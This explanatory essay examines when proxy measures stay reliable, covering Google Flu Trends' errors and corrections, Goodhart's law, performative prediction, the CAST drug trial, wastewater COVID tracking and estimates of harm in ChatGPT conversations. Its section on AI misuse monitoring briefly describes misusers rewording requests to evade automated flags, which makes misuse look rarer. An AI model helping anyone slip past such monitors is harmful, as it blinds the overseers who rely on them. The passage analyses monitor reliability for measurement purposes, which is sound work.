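Noticing an error is easier than removing it. Lazer's team tried to remove it with a model that combined Flu Trends with past CDC data. They had found that the errors were autocorrelated, meaning that a week in which Flu Trends ran high usually followed another such week. An error of this kind is partly predictable, so one can subtract some of it in advance. Lazer and colleagues give the equation:

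flu(t) = α + β1 × gflu(t) + β2 × flu(t−2) + β3 × [gflu(t−2) − flu(t−2)] + β4 × [gflu(t−3) − flu(t−3)] + seasonal term

Here flu(t) is the CDC's figure for week t and gflu(t) is Google's estimate. The seasonal term is a separate adjustment for each week of the year. The brackets contain Google's errors from two and three weeks ago. Last week's error would be more informative, but the model is designed for use before the CDC has published the figure needed to calculate it. Suppose Google estimated 6% two weeks ago and the CDC has since reported 4%. The first bracket is then 2 percentage points, and if such errors tended to last in past data, the fitted coefficients lower this week's estimate.

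Lazer's team compared three sets of estimates on weeks not used for fitting. Flu Trends alone had a mean absolute error of 0.486 points. A model using only past CDC figures and the time of year had an error of 0.311, and a model combining the two had an error of 0.232. Most of the improvement over Flu Trends came from data that the CDC published free every Friday, but adding the search data also cut the CDC-only model's error by a quarter.

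### What a yearly refit would have done

Google had a less ambitious remedy available, which was to refit its model after every season. Copeland and colleagues tested it, along with three other methods, on five weeks of the 2012–13 season. For the week of 13 January 2013, when the CDC's figure was 4.52%, they obtained these estimates (BSTS, a time-series method not shown in the table, gave 6.27%; the last row, added for comparison, is the persistence forecast):

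| Method | Estimate | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Live model | 10.56% | +6.04 |
| Same model, retrained on 2003–2012 | 8.21% | +3.69 |
| Lasso | 6.88% | +2.36 |
| Elastic Net | 5.82% | +1.30 |
| CDC's figure for the week before | 4.33% | −0.19 |

The retrained model still added all its queries into one sum. The Lasso and the Elastic Net instead weight each query separately. The Lasso penalizes the total size of the weights, which sets most of them to zero. When several queries rise and fall together, the Lasso's selection among them can be unstable, so the Elastic Net also penalizes the squares of the weights and often keeps more queries.

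With new data alone, the estimate was still 82% too high. Changing the method helped more, but even the Elastic Net estimate was 29% too high. Copeland and colleagues also ran the test knowing how the winter had turned out, which Google could not have known in autumn 2012. They expected yearly updates to improve accuracy, but acknowledged that more data would not settle how to handle "truly anomalous years". A model refitted in summer can only reflect how people searched in earlier winters.

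The persistence forecast was nearly perfect that week because doctor visits had levelled off. Two weeks earlier, when visits fell from 6.07% to 4.65%, it missed by 1.42 points, while the Elastic Net missed by 0.50. Over the last four weeks of Google's test, though, the average error was about 0.56 points for persistence, 1.21 for the Elastic Net and 2.98 for the retrained model.

### Google's last two versions

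In October 2013 Google announced an update, which it applied to estimates from 1 August onward. Christian Stefansen, an engineer quoted in eWeek's *Google Refining Flu Spread Methodology as Flu Season Approaches*, said the update used the previous winter's peak and would produce lower estimates. It is unclear what else changed, because Stefansen wrote a year later that the 2013–14 model had been retrained "still using the original method", which conflicts with the switch to the Elastic Net that Copeland and colleagues had described.

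The update made Google Flu Trends more accurate. Lazer and colleagues measured a mean absolute error of 0.211 points over its first 30 weeks, slightly below the 0.233 of a model that used only past CDC figures and the time of year. Their combined model had an error of 0.085. Thirty weeks were too few for these national differences to be statistically significant, but the combined model's advantage across the ten regions was significant. Google's errors were still autocorrelated nationally and in nine of the ten regions, so Google was leaving out a correction that outsiders could make with a short equation.

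For 2014–15 Google launched the first version of Flu Trends that took in CDC data during the season. By Yang and colleagues' measure, its error was 0.77 times that of the persistence forecast, the best ratio Flu Trends achieved in any regular season they tested. Kandula and Shaman, who looked at regional estimates, found no marked improvement over earlier versions. The new version ran for only one season, which was not enough to settle whether it was better. Google stopped publishing new estimates in August 2015 and announced in *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (2015) that it would give its search data to Columbia University, Boston Children's Hospital and Harvard, and the CDC's influenza division, so that they could build their own models. Google gave no reason for stopping, but Kandula and Shaman suspect that the publicity about the overestimates contributed.

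### Refitting every week

Santillana, Zhang and colleagues (2014) came closest to testing regular checks directly in *What Can Digital Disease Detection Learn from (an External Revision to) Google Flu Trends?* They took 100 queries that had followed the CDC's figures up to March 2009 and re-estimated flu levels for the following four years, refitting a Lasso model every week with the CDC data that would have been available by then. In 2012–13 the model's root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large misses, was 0.9 points, compared with 2.2 for Flu Trends. Their model was closer to the CDC's figure in every week of the season.

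The refitted model still overestimated the peak, putting it at 7.7% of doctor visits, when the CDC's figure was 6.1% and Google's highest estimate was 10.6%. Two weeks later, after the CDC data had shown the error, the model gave less weight to queries about flu incubation and more to "flu symptoms", and its estimates improved. Weekly checks can stop an error from lasting two years, but they can't prevent the first bad estimates after people change how they search, because the doctors' reports arrive later.

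ARGO, the model that Yang and colleagues developed (the name stands for "autoregression with Google search data"), adds the CDC's own past figures:

y(t) = µ + α1 × y(t−1) + … + α52 × y(t−52) + β1 × X1(t) + … + β100 × X100(t) + ε

The term y(t) is the logit of the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness in week t, and X1 to X100 are the logarithms of how often people searched for each of 100 terms. The model uses a full year of CDC figures as well as the current week's searches. Yang and colleagues refitted it every week on the latest 104 weeks of data so that outdated search habits would stop affecting the estimates. With 153 coefficients and 104 data points, ordinary regression has no unique solution, so they used the Lasso penalty. On average, only 14 of the 100 search terms kept a nonzero weight.

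From March 2009 to July 2015, ARGO's mean absolute error was 0.65 times that of the persistence forecast, while the ratio for Flu Trends was 1.83. In 2012–13 the ratios were 0.65 and 5.03. Yang and colleagues also reran the earlier method of Santillana's team, which refits the search terms weekly but leaves out past CDC figures, and its ratio was 1.05. Weekly refitting made the search-based estimates about as accurate as the persistence forecast, but clearly beating it required both searches and past CDC figures. This result supports Castle in the argument about simplicity, because ARGO was more accurate than the recency rule despite being far more complicated.

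ARGO also made errors. At the start of the swine flu outbreak in spring 2009, the past CDC figures kept its estimate too low, near the usual level for the season, and the next refit gave more weight to the searches. At the height of the 2012–13 season, the search data skewed its estimate, and it missed the peak by one week, compared with two for the method of Santillana's team and about four for Flu Trends. Yang and colleagues warn that changes to the search engine could make ARGO inaccurate again, though they expect it to recover quickly.

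These are all reconstructions by researchers who knew how Flu Trends had failed and designed their models accordingly. Such tests often use CDC figures that were revised later, but Yang and colleagues repeated theirs with the unrevised figures available at the time, and the results barely changed. No test of this kind can show how ARGO would have performed against a failure its designers had not already seen.

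### What the searches were worth

Flu Trends looks much better as one input to an estimate than it did alone. Its critics agree, and Lazer and colleagues call it "a triumph of big data engineering". *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* (Preis and Moat, 2014) added Flu Trends estimates to a constantly refitted model of past CDC figures. The mean absolute error fell most, by 52.7%, when the model was fitted to only four weeks of CDC data and was weak to begin with. It fell by 21% with 16 weeks of data and by 16.0% with 32.

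Searches help most when official figures are late. Lampos and colleagues measured this by giving their models CDC data that were either one or two weeks old. With a two-week lag, a model with only CDC data had an average error of 14.3% of the true figure, and adding their best search model cut it to 7.3%. With a one-week lag the error went from 8.2% to 5.7%. (Their best search model had not entirely got rid of the old problem. In 2012–13 its most influential group of queries included "nba injury report", which is a good indicator of winter.)

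Kandula and Shaman tried to correct Google's published estimates with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It combined the CDC's figures for the latest three weeks with Google's estimates for those weeks and the new week. The mean squared error fell by 44% outside 2012–13, from 0.382 to 0.215, and by 89% in 2012–13, from 5.753 to 0.617 (the abstract gives 80%). They conclude that Google could have avoided its extreme failures.

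Kandula and Shaman also report that the corrected estimates were more accurate than the CDC's own first releases, but their tables don't support this. The CDC error of 0.301 in this comparison appears to belong to a forecast made from CDC data one week ahead. Elsewhere they give the error of the first releases as 0.143, which is lower than the corrected estimates' 0.215. The correction was still useful because officials waiting for the first release have only a forecast to go on, and the corrected estimates were usually better than that forecast. In 2012–13, however, the forecast from CDC data alone was better, with an error of 0.431, so it would have been safer to ignore Flu Trends that winter than to correct its published estimates this way. ARGO did better in the same season, perhaps because it could reduce the weight of individual search terms, whereas Kandula and Shaman had only Google's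 finished estimate.

*Bring back Google Flu Trends*, an essay written after the COVID-19 pandemic began, argues that public health discarded something valuable along with the service's flaws. The essay relies partly on the doubtful comparison with the CDC's first releases, but its broader argument is sound, since several teams found that search data improved estimates based on doctors' reports. It also concedes that the pandemic changed how people search for infectious diseases, which makes a reliable system harder to build.

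All these corrections require doctors' reports to keep arriving. Lampos and colleagues found that CDC data improved their estimates if the data were no more than four or five weeks old. A health agency could therefore use search data to estimate flu levels during a short interruption in its reports. Nobody could have made these corrections in countries without official flu tracking.

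## When does a past correlation survive changes in users and incentives?

A country that used Flu Trends without any flu tracking of its own had to assume that sick people there searched in the way the model expected. Everyone who relies on a proxy makes an assumption of this kind between one check and the next. A short formula makes it explicit:

Q = a × p + b × (1 − p)

The true rate, p, is the share of cases in which some condition is present, and Q is the share of cases that give a signal. The chance of a signal is a when the condition is present and b when it is absent. Suppose the cases are conversations with an AI system, the condition is an attempt to misuse it, and the signal is an automatic flag. If 2% of conversations are attempts at misuse (p = 0.02), and the software flags half of those (a = 0.5) and 1% of harmless conversations (b = 0.01), then Q = 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.98 =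 0.0198, or 1.98% of all conversations.

That figure is close to 2% only by coincidence, since nearly half of the flagged conversations are harmless. To estimate misuse from flags, the developer has to turn the formula around:

estimated p = (Q − b) / (a − b)

The values of a and b come from an earlier comparison with a reference measure, such as experts' readings of a random sample. If misuse doubles to 4%, the software flags 2.96% of conversations, and the estimate correctly rises to 4%. The correlation survives any change in p as long as a and b do not change.

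### What happens when a or b changes

In the table below, the developer keeps using the old values, a = 0.5 and b = 0.01, whatever has really happened.

| What happens | True rate | a | b | Share flagged | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 2% | 0.5 | 0.01 | 1.98% | 2% |
| Harmless conversations set off more flags | 2% | 0.5 | 0.03 | 3.94% | 6% |
| Misusers learn to avoid the flag | 2% | 0.2 | 0.01 | 1.38% | 0.8% |
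| Misuse triples | 6% | 0.5 | 0.01 | 3.94% | 6% |

When b rises to 0.03, the estimate triples even though misuse has not increased. This resembles Google Flu Trends' error in 2012–13, if worried but healthy people did most of the extra searching. The resemblance is only approximate, since sick people may also have searched more.

When a falls to 0.2, perhaps because people have learned to reword their requests, the estimate drops from 2% to about 0.8%, which looks like a gain in safety. This error is harder to catch than an unexpected rise, because the developer was hoping for a fall and has less reason to start an investigation that might uncover the fault.

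The share of conversations flagged is 3.94% whether misuse has tripled or harmless conversations are setting off more flags, so we can't tell from the flags alone which has happened. Collecting more flags doesn't help, because the formula has three unknowns and the log supplies only one number.

How much damage a change does depends on how rare the condition is. The error in the estimate is

[(change in a) × p + (change in b) × (1 − p)] / (a − b)

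with the old values of a and b in the denominator. At p = 2%, a change in b counts 49 times as much as an equal change in a. If only one conversation in a thousand is an attempt at misuse, a rise in b from 1% to 1.1% is enough to triple the estimate. The severe cases that Sharma and colleagues counted in Claude conversations were rarer still. Priedhorsky and colleagues give an extreme example from disease tracking. In 2013, people requested the English Wikipedia article on rabies 1.6 million times, while the United States had two cases. Almost every request came from someone without rabies, so changes in the traffic carry practically no information about the disease.

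A fall in *a* distorts the estimate less, since at worst it hides all the misuse, which is 2% here. But the developer wanted to know about the misuse that it hides.

### A change of users and a change of meaning

Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to fit a model and the data to which it is later applied. The formula accounts for one kind, a change in p alone. A change in the mix of users (covariate shift) and a change in what the signal means (concept drift) both alter a or b, and they can look identical to an outside observer. Reweighting, which gives some users more weight in the average and others less, can correct only for the change in mix.

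Suppose that 90% of an AI system's conversations are with ordinary programmers and 10% are with security researchers, who discuss malware for good reasons. The monitoring software flags 0.5% of the programmers' harmless conversations and 5.5% of the researchers', which gives the average of 1% used above. In both groups, 2% of conversations are attempts at misuse, and the software flags half of those. More security researchers then start using the product, until they account for half of all conversations. The average share of harmless conversations flagged, b, rises to 3%, and the old fit gives an estimate of 6% misuse, although the true rate is still 2%.

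Nobody's behaviour has changed, though. The software still flags 1.49% of the programmers' conversations and 6.39% of the researchers'. If the developer again weights programmers at 90% and researchers at 10%, the combined share is 1.98%, and the old fit gives the correct answer of 2%.

Suppose instead that the developer makes the software more sensitive, and b rises to 3% in both groups. The share flagged is then 3.94% among both programmers and researchers, so every weighted average is also 3.94% and reweighting cannot remove the error. Reweighting also cannot correct for misusers who have learned to avoid the flag, unless only some known group has learned to avoid it and the developer can find out how much.

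Even for a change in the mix of users, reweighting requires the developer to know which group each user belongs to and to have old data on that group. Without those data, there are no old values of a and b to use. The old weights also give the misuse rate for the old mix of users. If the groups misuse the system at different rates, a developer who wants today's rate has to estimate each group's rate separately and average the results, weighted by each group's current share of users.

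Doctors' reports are biased too, because people who visit a clinic tend to be sicker than the population at large. Priedhorsky and colleagues note that health agencies can correct for this by age or region if they know how large the difference is. With internet data, fitting the model to official figures already corrects for much of any constant bias. Bias that drifts needs a different approach, such as a model that lets the relationship change over time, which the researchers admit may be hard to do well.

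The meaning of a reference measure can also change. In American surveys, the share of children whose parents reported an autism diagnosis rose thirtyfold between 1997 and 2015. Priedhorsky and colleagues think actual prevalence probably did not rise that much, since the diagnostic criteria changed and parents came to interpret them differently. A proxy fitted to the early survey results would later have appeared to fail, even if it still tracked actual prevalence as well as before.

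### When someone acts on the number

In the cases so far, users changed for reasons unrelated to the measure. Using a measure to make decisions gives them new reasons to change, as researchers in several fields have found independently.

The best-known version comes from central banking. In the early 1970s, central banks tried to control inflation by controlling the amount of money in the economy. Money can be measured in several ways, and each country chose the measure that had so far had the steadiest relationship with national income. In *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), the economist Charles Goodhart called Britain's experience after a 1971 policy change "troublesome and at times unhappy". By 1975 many of the relationships had broken down. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that any observed "statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed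 upon it" for purposes of control.

In a later account, reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart describes this as a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation. The oil shock and a property crash could have disturbed the relationships anyway. But Goodhart was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

Selection could explain part of that. If one picks the best of several past correlations, some of its lead was probably luck, and it will tend to weaken even if nobody puts pressure on it. (Google ran the same risk when it chose 45 queries from 50 million.) But this effect would only bring the chosen measure back to the level of the others. It wouldn't explain why the chosen measures did worse than the rest, so if Goodhart's impression was right, the observation is still suggestive.

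People usually quote Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's words: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is much stronger than Goodhart's, which says "tend to". It also omits his point that authorities who have set a target want to show that they have met it, so they may change their own behaviour or ignore manipulation that they notice. An AI company that publishes a falling misuse rate as evidence of safety has a similar reason not to examine the fall too closely.

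Under Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it and the more it will tend to damage the process it was meant to monitor. One of Campbell's examples is the share of crimes that a police force solves. Police under pressure to raise it could fail to record complaints. They could also offer a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including some that the burglar had not committed. In the formula, b goes up because the statistic now counts unsolved crimes as solved. The justice system also gets worse, since the burglars who confess to the most crimes get the lightest sentences. Campbell took these cases seriously but admitted that the evidence was mostly anecdotal.

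The economist Robert Lucas reached a related conclusion in 1976 through a more theoretical argument. An economic model summarises how people decide what to buy, save or produce. Those decisions depend on the policies people expect, so a change of policy alters both the decisions and the relationships in the model, even if nobody cheats. Lucas also argued that the features that make a model good at short-term forecasting are unrelated to its ability to predict the effects of a new policy. If he is right, a long record of good forecasts, collected while nobody was acting on them, is weak evidence of how a proxy will behave once someone does.

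Deception can work much faster. CSET, a technology policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives an example from 23 April 2013, when Syrian hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and announced that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. US share prices fell by $136 billion and recovered three minutes later. The exact cause is uncertain, but some trading programs had apparently treated the agency's tweets as reliable because they had nearly always been accurate. The programs didn't seem to take into account that no other news outlet was reporting an explosion.

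### Predictions that change what they predict

Another economist, Oskar Morgenstern, worried long before this that an authoritative forecast would affect the economy and so invalidate itself. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of the field, describes other scholars' later reply that if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, some forecast will in principle come true after everyone has reacted to it.

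In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues turned this idea into a theory of machine learning. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In their example, a bank estimates a high risk of default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The usual goal in machine learning is to find the model with the lowest error on a fixed data distribution, D. Here the data depend on which model the bank uses, so the distribution becomes D(θ), where θ stands for the model's parameters.

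One of their equations, which they present as a biased coin, also works for the loans. Let X be 1 for applicants who look risky and −1 for those who look safe:

prediction = 1/2 + θX

chance of default = 1/2 + μX + εθX

Before the bank does anything, the chance of default is one half plus μ for risky-looking applicants and one half minus μ for safe-looking ones. The parameter ε measures how strongly the bank's prediction affects that chance. If μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, 70% of the risky-looking applicants default at first. A model fitted to those data predicts 70%, the bank raises its interest rates accordingly, and 75% default. The retrained model predicts 75%, and then 76.25% default. After a few more rounds, the predicted and actual default rates both settle at about 76.7%.

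Perdomo and colleagues call the final model performatively stable, because retraining it on the data it has produced gives the same model. Retraining has made the predictions correct, but more of these applicants still default than before the bank had a model.

The most accurate model can also differ from the stable one. In this example, the model with the lowest average squared error has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.4. It predicts that 90% of the risky-looking applicants will default, while 80% actually do. Its error is still only 0.170, compared with 0.179 for the stable model, because it pushes outcomes further towards certainty, and nearly certain outcomes are easier to predict. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate predictions are always possible, however strongly they influence events, but adds that such predictions are often undesirable.

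*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of this research, distinguishes the theory from Goodhart's law. Goodhart's law predicts a breakdown, while researchers in this field look for models that still work on the data those models have changed. The main result of Perdomo and colleagues is that repeated retraining converges if the measure of error is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and a small change in the model has only a small effect on people. If any of these assumptions fails, retraining may never converge.

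This is a good reason not to give up on a proxy just because people react to it. But the theory covers only part of the flu story, because it assumes that the same model, used at two different times, produces the same data. News coverage and changes to Google's search engine break that assumption, and apart from the episode of the printed query, nothing suggests that the Flu Trends estimates themselves made people search. The bank also eventually learns who has defaulted, whereas an AI developer who sees only flags can keep retraining on them without learning how much misuse the flags miss.

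### When improving the proxy kills patients

Medical researchers have dealt with this problem for decades, and with better experiments than economists have. A trial that waits for patients to die or go blind can take many years, so researchers often use a surrogate endpoint, a quicker measurement such as blood pressure or tumour size. But a treatment may improve the measurement without helping the patient.

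Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, found the usual definitions too loose, because they required little more than a correlation. He proposed a stricter test. If a treatment has no effect on the surrogate, that should be valid evidence that it has no effect on the true outcome either, and the reverse. To make this work, he required that

λ(t | S, x) = λ(t | S)

Here λ is the death rate at time t, S is the history of the surrogate up to that time, and x is the treatment. The equation means that if you know a patient's surrogate readings, also knowing their treatment doesn't help you predict their risk of death. The surrogate must also be related to that risk, because otherwise a useless measurement could meet the condition.

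The formula for flags requires the chance of a flag given misuse to stay constant, because a flag is a consequence of misuse. Prentice's condition runs in the opposite direction and requires the risk of death given blood pressure to stay constant, because blood pressure comes before death. Both relationships become unreliable when a change affects one side without acting through the other.

So no measurement is a good surrogate in general. Prentice writes that blood pressure may be suitable for comparing two drugs that lower it, but probably not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Smoking history could help evaluate an anti-smoking campaign, but would be useless for evaluating a pill meant to prevent lung cancer, because the pill would work without changing how much anyone smoked.

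The condition is hard to meet even in favourable cases. Suppose researchers want to judge a breast-screening programme by how many women receive a diagnosis of advanced cancer, without waiting for deaths. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that women outside it are at almost no risk of dying from the disease, but narrow enough that women inside it face the same risk whether or not they were screened. Broadening the definition to meet the first requirement makes the second harder to meet. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a guide for planning trials, describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice. One difficulty is that checking them requires data on both the surrogate and the true outcome, when researchers chose a surrogate to avoid waiting for the true outcome.

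The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the classic example of what can go wrong when people act on a correlation. After a heart attack, people who have many premature heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart are more likely to die suddenly. *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias* recounts that doctors therefore prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats, although nobody had verified that this prevented deaths.

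CAST tested the idea directly. According to the *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients who had survived a heart attack and had at least six premature beats an hour. One of three drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them (75%). Only these patients went on to the main trial, which randomly assigned them to receive the drug or a placebo. The design favoured the drugs, since everyone in the trial had already responded to them on the proxy measure.

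The investigators stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months because too many patients were dying. At that point total mortality was 2.5 times as high on the drugs as on placebo, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 4.5. The final report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), gives these numbers:

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
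|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths from arrhythmia, but those deaths were more than two and a half times as common among patients who took them as among those who didn't. The two groups did not differ in how often patients fainted, developed heart failure, had another heart attack or suffered several other nonfatal problems, so these events gave no warning of the danger. In 1991 the investigators still didn't know how the drugs had killed people.

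The correlation that misled the doctors may have been real, since untreated patients with extra beats did have a higher risk of sudden death. But it didn't follow that removing the beats would remove the risk, and the drugs evidently did harm by some other route. Fleming and DeMets write in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* that a treatment's effect on the surrogate must reliably predict its effect on the patient. Cholesterol failed this requirement for hormone replacement therapy after menopause. The therapy lowered cholesterol, and people with low cholesterol have less heart disease, but a randomised trial found that the therapy increased heart problems.

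CAST also has limits as evidence. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a recent review, criticizes doctors for applying the result to many kinds of heart patients who were not in the trial. Prentice would presumably agree that a surrogate's success or failure in one group of patients does not necessarily carry over to another.

CAST is most relevant to AI developers when they change a model to improve a metric. If a new version produces fewer flags, or gets better ratings from the users whose ratings the developer trained it on, the developer may have reduced harm or only the visible sign of harm. An earlier correlation between flags and harm can't show which, because it was measured before anyone tried to reduce the flags. The comparison is imperfect, since developers can inspect a model in ways that cardiologists couldn't inspect a heart in 1989. But patients in CAST died even though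 nobody was gaming the measure.

### Virus in the sewage

Some proxies remain reliable when people's behavior changes. People with COVID-19 shed the virus's genetic material into sewage whether or not they feel ill or take a test. Early in the pandemic, the amount in wastewater closely tracked the number of laboratory-confirmed cases. In January 2022, the US government began sending out free home tests. People rarely report the results, so the official count began to miss many infections.

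Boehm, Wolfe and colleagues (2023), in *Divergence of wastewater SARS-CoV-2 and reported laboratory-confirmed COVID-19...*, studied what this did to the correlation. They analysed more than 700 daily samples from each of three treatment plants in northern California, taken between December 2020 and January 2023. To correct for how much human waste a sample contained, they divided the amount of coronavirus by the amount of a harmless pepper virus that people excrete. They then fitted a line for the time before 1 May 2022 and allowed it to change afterwards:

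Y = b + mX + nD + kDX

X is the logarithm of the virus measurement and Y is the logarithm of the reported case rate. D is 0 before 1 May and 1 from then on. Here b is the intercept and has nothing to do with false signals. If n differs from zero, the line has moved up or down, and if k differs from zero, its slope has changed.

In Sacramento the slope stayed at 0.88, while the intercept fell from −0.26 to −0.87. San Jose showed the same pattern, and in San Francisco both the slope and the intercept fell. The same amount of virus in the sewage now corresponded to fewer reported cases. Someone who treated the case count as the truth would have concluded that the sewage data had begun to overestimate cases, as Flu Trends once overestimated flu.

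A third measure pointed to the opposite conclusion. The positivity rate, the share of laboratory tests that find the virus, needn't change when people test less, provided that infected and uninfected people cut back about equally. Boehm and colleagues found no break in May 2022 between the wastewater data and the positivity rate, but they did find one between the positivity rate and the case count. The case count no longer fitted the other two series, and home testing is a good explanation.

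The pattern was national. In *Use of Wastewater Metrics to Track COVID-19 in the US*, Varkila, Montez-Rath and colleagues (2023) tested how well wastewater levels identified weeks with high reported case rates in 268 counties. The AUC, a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, fell from 0.95 in the first quarter of 2022 to 0.84 in the second and 0.72 in the third. They attribute the decline to home testing, and cite an analysis which found that people had reported only 3% of nearly 400 million home tests.

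Their data leave some room for doubt, because wastewater also became a worse guide to hospital admissions, which home tests shouldn't affect much. Varkila and colleagues suggest that vaccination, earlier infections and milder strains had made infected people less likely to be hospitalized, and that hospitals were testing fewer of the patients they admitted. This explanation is plausible, but nobody measured the true number of infections in these counties, so the case for wastewater depends on its agreement with the positivity rate and on an argument about how the signal arises.

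The argument is strong. In the formula for signals, b is close to zero because people who have never had the virus don't shed it, and a depends on the body and hardly at all on what people decide, read in the news or stand to gain. The value of a could still change if a new variant made people shed more or less, and Boehm and colleagues cite a study from Arizona that inferred such a change between the Delta and Omicron waves. The CDC's wastewater programme advised against using the data to estimate how many people are infected, partly because researchers know too little about shedding. The correlation has lasted better as a guide to rises and falls. In the winter of 2023–24, *Identification of Statewide Hotspots for Respiratory Disease Targets Using Wastewater Monitoring Data* found that wastewater data in Ohio had a correlation of 0.96 with positive tests and 0.88 with reported cases.

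### Conditions under which a correlation lasts

Past accuracy is weak evidence that a and b will hold still in future. Priedhorsky and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a proxy should also give an argument for why it ought to keep working. CSET's advice is similar in spirit: machine-learning models do worst where someone wants to defeat them or where familiar relationships suddenly break, and best where new data keep arriving and no single decision carries high stakes. Taken together with the cases above, this suggests that a correlation will probably last if:

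- cases without the condition seldom give the signal, or do so at a steady rate, as with sewage and unlike the Wikipedia article on rabies;
- people can't easily alter the signal, or have nothing to gain by it;
- the company that runs the system has left alone whatever affects the signal, or has measured the effect of each change;
- new users belong to groups that were in the old data, and someone knows how large each group now is;
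- nobody is acting on the proxy, or their actions can change it only by changing the condition itself;
- the last comparison with a reference measure is recent, and the reference measure still means what it used to.

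## How accurately can usage data show how often an AI system causes harm?

In October 2025 OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, estimated how many of its users show signs of a mental-health crisis. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives two rates for each kind of sign, one for the people who use ChatGPT in a given week and one for messages:

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
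|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

In the suicide row, the figure for users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The rows also overlap because some people show more than one kind of sign.

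ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. The technology newsletter Platformer calculated that 0.07% of them was 560,000 people and 0.15% was 1.2 million.

### What OpenAI counted

These are estimates of how many people show signs of distress, and OpenAI did not estimate how many people ChatGPT had harmed. Mental-health symptoms exist in every society, as the company points out, so a service with hundreds of millions of users will have some in crisis. The 0.15% could be the same whether ChatGPT had worsened these people's condition, improved it or not affected it.

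Getting from distress to harm takes at least two more quantities:

people harmed = people in crisis × chance of a bad response × chance that a bad response does harm

(This still leaves out anyone who was well until a chatbot encouraged a delusion.) OpenAI's rates concern only the first factor.

OpenAI estimated that an October 2025 update to its GPT-5 model reduced the rate of responses that fell short of its guidelines by 65% in real conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems. But the company published only the reduction, not the rates before and after. A fall from 10% to 3.5% and a fall from 1% to 0.35% are both reductions of 65%, but they would leave very different numbers of people with bad advice.

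OpenAI also tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations of this kind, with AI graders marking the responses. The August version of GPT-5 met the guidelines in 27% of cases and the October version in 92%, so failures fell by 89%, more than in real traffic. How OpenAI chose the test cases may explain some of the difference. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built the test around cases its existing models handled badly. A new model can do better on such a test partly because it fails on different conversations from the old one.

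In 2026, the research organisation Transluce independently tested 77 versions of various companies' models in more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users in crisis. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled with less clear-cut cases, such as role-play about suicide. The test is useful evidence of how models respond to a crisis, but it can't show how often crises occur, because Transluce chose how many to simulate.

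The third factor is the hardest to measure because it depends on what people do after they close the app. Some of the evidence is now in lawsuits. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported that a California court had combined multiple mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding. Lawsuits can establish what happened to particular people, but those who sue are not a random sample of users.

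Psychiatrists and psychologists also compared more than 1,800 responses from the October model and older ones. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses from the October model than from GPT-4o, an earlier model. The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI calls fair reliability. They were judging whether ChatGPT's responses were desirable, not whether the users were in crisis, so their agreement doesn't measure the accuracy of the prevalence estimates. Some agreement is also expected by chance. If clinicians called half of the responses undesirable, two of them guessing at random would agree 50% of the time. OpenAI published no comparable agreement figure for the labels behind the 0.07% and 0.15% estimates.

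OpenAI warned that its estimates "may change materially" as its definitions, methods and users' behavior change, and that later measurements may not be directly comparable. It doesn't seem to have published newer rates. Its February 2026 update mentions more than 900 million weekly users but gives no new prevalence figures. By September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), the number of users had passed one billion. When OpenAI announced a feature that alerts a person chosen by the user, it called serious situations "rare" without giving a rate. Multiplying the 2025 rates by a billion would give 700,000 and 1.5 million people, but this assumes that the rates haven't changed.

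### One case in 10,000

OpenAI compares the measurement problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 contains a certain kind of harm, and that a grader detects 90% of these cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of other conversations. In a million conversations, the grader finds 90 of the 100 real cases and also flags about 1,000 of the other 999,900. That makes about 1,090 flags, or 11 in every 10,000 conversations, and only about 8% of the flags are correct.

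The next table shows what happens to the flags when one of these quantities changes:

| In a million conversations | Real cases | Cases detected | False alarms | Total flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 1,090 | 8% |
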